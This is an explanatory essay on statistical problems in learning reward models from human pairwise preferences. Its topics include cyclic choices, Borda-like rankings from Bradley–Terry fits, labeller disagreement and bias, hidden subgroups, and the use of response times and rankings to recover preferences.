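Equal scores might make a developer suspicious, but a lopsided cycle produces unequal scores that look like an ordinary ranking. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. They rank A above C and C above B, although people usually choose C over A and B over C. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so A's large margin over B also raises its score above C's. When people compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank the answers by their total share of wins, a voting rule known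 as the Borda count.

Even without a cycle, this rule can fail to give the highest score to an answer that most people prefer to each alternative. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, B gets the highest score. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show that when each pair has a single label, an answer that wins all its comparisons comes first, even if the others form a cycle. For pairs with several labels, they propose training on the majority verdict alone. This puts the majority's favourite first again, but it removes the difference between 51% and 99%, and the Bradley–Terry model calculates its scores from such differences.

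### When a reward exists

Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition. Choice probabilities have a Bradley–Terry reward if and only if we can assign each answer a positive number h(x, y) such that, for every compared pair,

(how often y beats y′) / (how often y′ beats y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then log h. In the two-thirds cycle, h(A) would have to be twice h(B), and h(B) twice h(C). That would make h(A) four times h(C), but A beats C only half as often as C beats A.

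Choices can violate the condition even when they contain no majority cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two-thirds of the time. Given the first two rates, the condition requires A to beat C 80% of the time. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 0.47, 0 and −0.47. With these scores, the reward model ranks the options correctly, but it predicts that A beats C 72% of the time and that A beats B and B beats C about 61% of the time each, when all three true rates are two-thirds.

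Developers can also look at how they produced the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model fits winners and losers drawn independently from two sources, so Pukdee and colleagues suggest doubting the model when, for example, a developer makes the winning answer by editing the losing one.

### The closest fit on the pairs shown

If no reward meets the condition, training with unlimited data still converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities. Closeness here means the average KL divergence over the pairs in the data, weighted by how often people compare each pair.

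The choice of pairs can therefore decide which answer comes first, even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose nobody compares C with A in the two-thirds cycle. Scores of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C fit the other two pairs perfectly, and the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although C actually wins two-thirds of the time. If the developer leaves out the comparison between A and B instead, B comes first, and if they leave out the one between B and C, C does.

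Pukdee and colleagues tested the result in a simulation. They started with Bradley–Terry preferences over 16 items, then distorted them so that no reward fits exactly but the closest reward stays the same. The table shows how far the learned reward is from that closest reward, and the average error in the predicted probabilities.

| Comparisons | Reward error, model holds | Reward error, model fails | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, model fails |
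|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward error falls in both cases. When the model fails, the error in the probabilities levels off near 0.066, more than twice the error when the model holds, though it was still falling slowly and may settle a little lower. A developer who checked only whether the scores stabilized as the data grew would miss the problem. Comparing predicted and observed percentages on pairs that many people have judged would reveal it.

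### Richer features and more cycles

A cycle affects a reward model only if its features distinguish the answers involved. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a model that knows the true probabilities. Let p be the true probability for a pair, and let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the features can't tell apart from it. Then

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(margin)).

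The first term is the embedding loss, the information that the features discard. The second is the agreement cost, which measures how far the remaining probabilities are from fitting any reward.

If A, B and C in the two-thirds cycle have the features from Dong and colleagues' earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a model with only the first feature can't tell A from C. Against B, one of them wins two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, which averages to one half. Every p̃ is therefore one half, so equal scores fit perfectly, and the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. With both features, the model can distinguish all three answers, so the embedding loss is zero, but the total is still 0.057, all of it agreement cost.

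Adding features never increases the embedding loss. Dong and colleagues also prove that the agreement cost is at least one-eighteenth of the average squared cycle sum, with less weight on triples that contain a very one-sided pair. A lower limit on the cost of cycles rises as the features improve. They conclude that a reward model's features can be too rich as well as too poor.

They measured both terms on joke ratings, rankings of sushi types, and MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot conversations. In all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. They report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions for jokes and sushi, but say only that this may also be true for MT-Bench.

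Cycles alone can't explain why the total loss rises again as features are added. If the richer features include the poorer ones, a reward model can ignore the additions and do exactly as well as before, so the lowest achievable loss can't go up. An increase must come from how the scores were fitted or restricted. With limited data, unnecessary features also require more comparisons. The decomposition is more useful for diagnosing the remaining loss. When the features are already rich and most of that loss is agreement cost, neither better features nor more labels will remove it.

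Dong and colleagues also consider a developer who repeatedly fits the features and reward, then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. No step in this procedure directs it towards the best set of features, and in a ten-round simulation the total excess loss rose. The procedure can stop only when the reward is the same for every answer the model still produces, because any difference in score would shift the model again.

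### Do individual people choose in cycles?

A sensible rule of thumb can produce a cycle. Suppose a labeller picks the more accurate of two answers if they notice a difference in accuracy, and otherwise picks the clearer one. Answers A, B and C score 2, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 6, 4 and 2 for clarity, and the labeller notices only accuracy differences greater than 1. The labeller chooses A over B and B over C because of clarity, but C over A because of accuracy.

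In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed an experiment around a rule of this kind, using five gambles that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to compare neighbouring gambles by their payoffs and the two extreme gambles by their odds.

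Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the 8 whose first choices showed this pattern, and had each of them choose 20 times between every two gambles. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose each gamble over the next in line between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched this student's choices between neighbouring gambles would predict that the student would choose the first over the last 99.7% of the time.

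The experiment shows that reliable cycles are possible, but not that they are common, since Tversky designed the gambles to produce them and selected the participants. Earlier studies that Tversky cites found no significant violations of transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even these results don't establish cyclic preferences. They describe an academic adviser who always prefers to meet a student at the place closest to that day's classroom. She ranks three places A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Each ranking is transitive, yet over many meetings her choices form the two-thirds cycle. She makes no errors, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices from different days.

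If a person follows some transitive order on every occasion, their choice frequencies must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

and the same for every other arrangement of the three letters. The adviser's frequencies give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested these inequalities on Tversky's data and on more than 20 other studies. They found violations about as often as chance would produce at a 5% error rate. For the student described above, the total for the first, third and last gambles is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit of 1. But each frequency comes from only 20 choices, so the total has a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the excess of 0.15.

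Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reports that early replications of Tversky's lottery task supported the original findings, but more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Their model of choice between lotteries predicts transitive or cyclic preferences, depending on its parameters. Violations of weak stochastic transitivity can't settle the question, because the adviser violates it too. But all the violations in Tversky's experiment went in the expected direction. This somewhat favours Tversky's account, because a rule that predicts where the cycles will occur explains more than a free mixture of orders.

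Under either explanation, the cycle sum can be nonzero, and then no single reward fits the choices. The remedies differ, however. If the developer adds the day of the week to the prompt, a separate reward for each day fits the adviser's choices. Extra context wouldn't help with a labeller who follows the rule about accuracy and clarity, because their preference is cyclic on every occasion.

### Looking for cycles in preference data

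Counting cycles in the labels overstates how often preferences are cyclic, because noise creates cycles too. If people choose at random and each of the three pairs gets one label, the labels form a cycle 25% of the time. Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds, with margins of 1 between A and B and between B and C, the labels form a cycle about 13% of the time. For the two-thirds cycle, the figure is only 33%.

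In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) provide a test that allows for noise. It finds the scores that best fit the comparisons, then checks whether the remaining discrepancies are larger than random errors would produce. They developed it mainly for comparisons with numerical results, and found persistent cycles among American basketball teams.

They also prove that the test can't detect anything if the comparison graph is a tree, meaning a connected graph without loops, because scores can then fit the comparisons perfectly whatever people prefer. The same is true of typical data sets for reward models, whose graphs consist of separate pairs. The lack of visible cycles in these data is therefore no evidence that the labellers' preferences are transitive.

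To find out whether choices form a cycle, a developer would have to collect repeated labels for all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. By a standard calculation, about 25 independent labels per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting a cycle in which each answer is preferred to the next two-thirds of the time. Pooling many prompts would reduce the number of labels needed for each prompt and let the developer estimate how common cycles are overall.

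Language models now supply many preference labels, and their choices can also be cyclic. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the probability of a cycle in 20 models' choices on material from Quora. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the cycles come from models that favour whichever option appears in a particular position. Excluding the models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. Because of this bias, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varies the order of presentation when it looks for cycles in models' judgments of UltraFeedback answers.

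Like the adviser, a language model may switch between orders. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits several transitive orders to a model's choices instead of one, and can recover the separate orders even when the combined choices look incoherent. Disagreement between human labellers produces cycles in the same way, so it helps to know whose choices a data set combines.

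### Pairwise preference models

A developer can avoid the problem by training a model that takes both answers at once and predicts which one people will choose. Such a model doesn't have to score each answer separately, so it can represent any cycle. But it needs a separate calculation for each pair, so comparing 16 answers takes 120 calculations, while a reward model needs only 16 scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to reduce this computation.

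The General Preference Model gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates the log-odds for a pair from their lists. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that y beats y′ are a constant times the sine of the angle from y to y′. If we place A, B and C a third of a turn apart and set the constant to about 0.80, the model exactly reproduces the cycle in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time.

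This version can't represent an answer that beats all three. On the circle, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and no half-circle contains A, B and C. Longer lists solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed list length, there is some cycle for which the lists can't represent an answer that beats every member.

Their own model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part:

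log-odds that y beats y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + (cyclic term for y and y′).

In the lopsided cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A each 60% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, with a cycle sum of 3.01. The split assigns a third of that sum to each pair as its cyclic term, leaving 1.19, −0.60 and −0.60. Rewards of 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B produce these differences, up to rounding. The reward alone ranks A first, so it wrongly predicts that A usually beats C. Adding the cyclic term recovers C's 60% majority.

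With Gemma-2B-it as the base, this combined model improved on earlier models by 1.23% on the benchmark RewardBench 2. It did particularly well on the benchmark's Ties section. That is weak evidence about cycles, since a model can improve at recognising near-equal answers for other reasons.

### Training without a reward

Without a reward, a developer needs another objective for the language model. One option is to maximise how often its answers beat those of a fixed opponent, such as the model before training. This again gives each answer a single score, its average win rate against that opponent. In the lopsided cycle, if the opponent gives all three answers equally often, A has the highest win rate, at 60%. The trained model would favour A, even though C beats A 60% of the time.

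Nash learning makes the opponent adapt. It treats training as a game between two language models, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer, and looks for

max over π of (min over π′ of P(π beats π′)),

where π is the model in training and π′ is any possible opponent. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, from which neither side can gain by changing its answers. Since the game is symmetric, the equilibrium model wins at least half the time against every opponent.

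In the two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium gives A, B and C equally often. In the lopsided cycle, it gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. C beats A and loses only narrowly to B, while A's large margin over B matters little because the equilibrium rarely gives B. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium always gives that answer. So if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, Nash learning and reward maximisation choose the same answer.

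Without a reward, developers can't filter answers by a minimum score or pick the best of N by scoring each one separately, and if the N answers form a cycle, there may be no best one. The equilibrium also depends on which answers are available. In the lopsided cycle, the model gives A a sixth of the time, but if C were removed, it would always give A.

Nash learning uses the probability of winning as its payoff, so it also doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. A slight preference that 90% of people share counts for more than a strong preference that 60% share.

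## What if the label depends on who is asked and how?

Suppose a prompt has two answers, one accurate and the other longer but less accurate, and labellers pick the longer one 60% of the time. If we ask one person, the accurate answer wins 40% of the time. If we take the majority vote of five people, it wins 32% of the time, and with 1,000 people it practically never does. About 600 of the 1,000 labels will favour the longer answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 63%, so we would be very confident in the wrong order. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score the worse answer about 0.41 higher.

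More labels don't help because the error is systematic and tends to push labellers towards the same answer. Random errors, such as misreading a sentence, are as likely to favour one answer as the other, so they average out. Chambers and colleagues' theorem on noisy choices doesn't cover this systematic error because it requires people to choose the better answer more than half the time.

### How often labellers agree

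Two people who compare the same answers often choose differently. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement rates from earlier work of 73–77% for summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot answers, and 60% for music. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found 56.0% agreement for persuasive arguments, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses, while *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on 300 pairs. Experts don't necessarily agree more. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a data set where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair on a five-point scale, and found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Full agreement is rarer with more people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the data points.

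People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left those comparisons out of their tests.

An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. Two labellers agree about 63% of the time if each independently chooses the better answer 75% of the time. The rate is the same if three-quarters of people firmly prefer one answer and the rest firmly prefer the other, or if each labeller independently picks the *worse* answer 75% of the time because it is longer. More labels would average out the random mistakes in the first case, but they wouldn't settle the disagreement in the second or remove the shared bias in the third.

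Repeating questions can separate carelessness from firm disagreement, because people with firm preferences repeat their choices. But neither repeating questions nor averaging over more people can detect a bias that affects people the same way every time. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose from 0.24 for one person's rating of a text to 0.74 for the average of about nine people's ratings. This means that another nine people would give a similar average, but that average could still be wrong.

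### Length, order and the form of the question

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them and where they appeared. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, nearly three times the difference for lists and headings. In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, the difference for length fell to 1.84 points.

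A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, since they may contain more useful information. It is more worrying when the preferred answers score worse on a separate measure of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that winning answers were systematically longer and that Bradley–Terry scores were negatively associated with ratings on safety-critical criteria.

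The order in which people see the answers also affects their ratings. When Broukhim and colleagues showed answers one after the other, people rated the second about 2.6 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100. Developers can randomise the order, which turns this systematic error into a random one. For example, if appearing second adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds, an answer with a true margin of 1 wins 82% of the time when it appears second and 62% when it appears first. With a random order it wins 72% of the time, close to the 73% it would win without the effect. Randomising the order doesn't remove the effect of length, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

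Position effects are hard to recognise when the order of the answers isn't randomised. Labels in MultiPref favour the second answer by 1.78 to 1. This may be a position effect, or the better models' answers may have come second more often.

People can prefer different answers when they hear them instead of reading them. Broukhim and colleagues had about nine people read each answer and about nine others hear it in a synthetic voice. The same answer had the higher average rating in both groups for 53 of 100 prompts, which is no better than chance. Some of the disagreements were near-ties, and the groups agreed more often when the differences in ratings were large. But format did change people's preferences, in different directions for different prompts.

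The way the question is asked also affects the label. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys put a pair in the intended order 66.9% of the time when they compared the documents directly, but only 54.2% when they scored each one against a list of criteria. Comparisons also took less than half as long. This supports the usual practice of asking for comparisons, at least if the documents really differed in quality as intended.

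The label can still depend on which quality people are asked to compare. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of comparisons, each answer won on at least one of these criteria. A developer who asks only about relevance would therefore sometimes get the opposite label from one who asks about naturalness.

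### Preferences or biases?

To correct a bias, we first have to distinguish it from a preference. Suppose that the log-odds of choosing y over y′ are

(w + b) · (length of y − length of y′),

where w measures how much a person values length and b how much length sways them against their own judgment. The choices determine the sum w + b. A person who values detail (w = 1, b = 0) and a person who is merely impressed by long answers (w = 0, b = 1) make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart.

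Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which includes all the habits, biases and reasoning that turn what the person wants into what they do. An observer sees only the person's behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, such as one that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

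For example, suppose someone always chooses the longer answer. They may like long answers and choose what they like. They may not care and choose the longer answer out of habit. Or they may hate long answers and always choose the answer they like less. The Bradley–Terry model with a temperature T also allows the last explanation if T can be negative, because reversing the sign of every reward and of T leaves every choice probability the same.

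Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out strange ones when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is simpler than any realistic account of human biases. For every realistic account, there is also another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite.

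This ambiguity is worse than those of scale and origin, because some of the rewards it allows would lead a developer to do harm. It also remains even if we watch the person in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which we can't derive from behaviour. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so we must already share some such assumptions.

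A developer who corrects for length makes such an assumption by setting w to zero. This attributes the whole effect of length to bias, so the developer can subtract that effect from the reward. If readers do value detail, the correction introduces a new systematic error. Comparisons can't show whether the assumption is right, but a fact-check or a test of what readers learned from each answer might.

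### What response times can add

One reply is to record response times as well as choices. These can show which option has the higher average utility, provided that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose a test for whether option x has at least as high an average utility as y. Option x passes if, at every moment, at least as many people have chosen x as y so far. Suppose that 60 of 100 people eventually choose x. If 25 have chosen x and 15 have chosen y after five seconds, and x is never behind at any other moment, x passes. If 10 have chosen x and 30 have chosen y after five seconds, x fails, and we can't draw a conclusion from the test.

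The test works because the people who have decided by a given moment are those whose preference exceeds a certain strength. If x is ahead at every moment, then at every level of strength, at least as many people prefer x that strongly as prefer y. The average preference must then favour x or be a tie, and we don't need to know how much faster people decide when their preferences are stronger.

This answers Armstrong and Mindermann only in part. The link between speed and strength is an assumption about how people make decisions, though a well-supported one. In tasks with right answers, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, psychologists have repeatedly found that people take longer when the numbers are closer. But a person who is impressed by length may also choose the longer answer quickly, and the test would then count the bias as a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues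 acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate this inference.

Response times for texts also include the time it takes to read them. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, people took 79 seconds on average to judge a pair of texts and 136 seconds to judge a pair of recordings. They also became faster with practice, while their ratings stayed stable. A developer would have to remove such effects before treating a fast choice as a strong preference.

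### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C every time.

If the developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, with scores of 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A wins 60% of their comparisons. If the developer drops the comparisons between B and C, A ranks first with 0, and B and C tie at −0.41, although everyone prefers B to C.

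B comes first in the full data because its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C. This average is the Borda count from the last section. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model always ranks answers by their Borda count when it is fitted with a penalty on large scores to unlimited data that covers all pairs equally often.

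The proof covers any kind of "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. Examples include the labeller's identity, their mood, a bias, or the instructions they were following. In every case the reward model has to give each answer a single score, which combines preferences from different contexts much as an election combines votes.

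Like most elections, this one gives voters a reason to be dishonest. If the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average win rate falls to 40%, and their favourite, A, comes first with 60%.

#### Majorities and averages

A developer may want to maximise average utility instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while a few depend on it. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit each for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units each for the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out.

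No other way of fitting the comparisons would reliably solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that uses only comparisons, there are preferences for which it ranks answers differently from their average utility, even with unlimited data. The Borda count does give the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for each one. The grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most sentences.

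They also tested a case where the labelling instructions are the hidden context. In the HH-RLHF data set, some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. This happened 52.4% of the time for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1% for one trained on both. A developer can't simply use the harmlessness model, because it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

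Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and use the low end. This reduced the figure for the combined data from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A developer can use this method without knowing which instructions a labeller followed. One who does know could train a separate reward model for each set of instructions and decide openly how to combine them.

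#### Averages from response times

Response times can also help to recover average utility from people who disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decisions. A person gathers noisy evidence about two answers until the total reaches a threshold b in favour of one of them. The evidence accumulates at an average speed v, equal to the difference in utility between the answers. If we ignore the response times, the probability of choosing the first answer is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

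In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer x to y by 1 unit and 40% prefer y to x by 4 units, so y has the higher average utility. If b is 1, about 53% of choices favour x. But the people with the strong preference decide about three times as fast on average. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from how long it took. With these weights, the choices average to the true mean difference in utility, whatever the mix of preferences. The method works even if every labeller is anonymous and makes only one choice.

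In simulations and on an existing data set of choices between sooner and later rewards, the method did as well as a version that knew the threshold b in advance. The error of a method that used only the choices stopped falling as data was added. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports better results with response times than with choices alone, in tests on comparisons of images. There is less evidence for text, because standard preference data sets for language models don't record response times. Echenique and colleagues also assume in their main results that everyone has the same threshold. Without that assumption, a cautious labeller with a strong preference could look like a hasty one with a weak preference.

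### Different people, identical comparisons

Pairwise data can also hide the pattern of disagreement completely. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50-50 in both populations, so pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them.

| | Divided population | Mixed population |
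|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Favourite is A | 50% | 33% |
| Favourite is B | 0% | 33% |
| Favourite is C | 50% | 33% |

If each comparison comes from a different anonymous person, the two populations produce the same data, however many comparisons the developer collects. Equal scores for A, B and C fit that data perfectly, so the developer has no misfit to detect, whereas a cycle would produce one.

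The difference can matter in practice, for example when a developer can offer every user a choice of two answers. Offering A and C gives everyone in the divided population their favourite, but only two-thirds of the mixed population. Offering A and B gives only half of the divided population their favourite. Yet the pairwise data make all three pairs look equally good.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one answer may be more or less likely to like another. The paper proves that with three or more answers, infinitely many such distributions give the same probability for every pairwise choice. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't show which tastes go together, which a developer needs to know to predict one preference from another.

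Hidden subgroups cause the same difficulty. If 60% of choices favour A over B, it may be that everyone chooses A 60% of the time, that 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or that 20% always choose A and the rest choose at random. *Position*, a 2026 paper on training models for people who disagree, argues that pooled comparisons can't identify both the sizes of conflicting groups and the preferences within them, whatever the sample size. In its simulation with two opposed groups, the pooled model's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.008 across the whole population but 0.06–0.07 within the groups, so a developer who checked only the overall error would think the model was working well.

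### Asking for the best of three

Asking people which of the three answers is best distinguishes the divided population from the mixed one. Nobody in the divided population chooses B, while a third of people in the mixed population do, so the chance that none of ten people from the mixed population choose B is less than 2%.

Combining this question with ordinary comparisons gives the share of people who hold each order. Everyone who prefers B to C either ranks B first or ranks the answers A, B, C. So

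share who rank A, B, C = (share who prefer B to C) − (share who choose B as the best of three).

For the divided population this is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, and for the mixed population it is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use this relationship to prove that best-of-three choices identify their normal distribution, except for changes that affect no choice. They also give a practical method for estimating the distribution, which improved predictions of individual preferences on several real data sets.

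Three-way choices don't fully solve the problem unless we assume a normal distribution. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so describing a population takes 23 independent percentages. The four possible sets of three answers each provide at most five independent percentages, for a total of at most 20. Different populations can therefore still give identical three-way data, and we would have to ask about all four answers at once to tell them apart.

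Developers sometimes discard the necessary information by splitting a labeller's ranking into separate pairs before training. In our example, the full rankings would distinguish the two populations, but the separated pairs can't.

Ranking more answers also takes more work, and tired labellers may make more mistakes. But there is some evidence that the work is worthwhile. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people judge text summaries and image adjustments using six interfaces. They recommend lists that let people rank several options, allow ties and show how far apart the options are.

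### Knowing who made each choice

Recording the labellers' identities can partly serve the same purpose, because it links the comparisons that one person made. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the divided population, but only a third of them do in the mixed population. Two comparisons per person are therefore enough to tell these populations apart if the developer knows which choices came from the same person.

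*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that when each person provides a limited amount of data, pairwise comparisons are in general not enough to identify people's hidden preferences, even with infinitely many people. Rankings of three or more answers are enough, even if incomplete. The paper's method uses such data to sort labellers into types and trains a language model for each type. It can then combine these into a single model that minimizes the greatest loss to any type.

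Developers can also use labellers' identities to check whether a different group would have given different labels. Jha compared experts and crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. They could disagree this often even if they had the same preferences. If every labeller in both groups had an 82% chance of picking the same particular answer on each item, the groups would choose opposite winners on about 9% of such items by chance.

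Jha also found that three language models acting as judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This could reflect a real difference between the groups, but it could also mean that the crowdworkers' labels were less noisy. Both groups' labels gave the same overall ranking of the six chatbots in the data set. That is little help in training a reward model, which learns from the individual labels and not from the averages.

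Many data sets can't support even this kind of check. Jha had to exclude two others, PRISM because only one person judged each conversation, and HelpSteer2 because it contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

With several comparisons per person, a developer can also estimate how strongly length affects each labeller's choices. If the effect is twice as large for one labeller as for another, at least one of them is biased or has unusual tastes. But this method detects only differences between labellers. If they all overrate long answers to the same extent, their choices will look like a shared preference for detail, and the developer will need other evidence, such as a check of the facts in each answer, to find the mistake.
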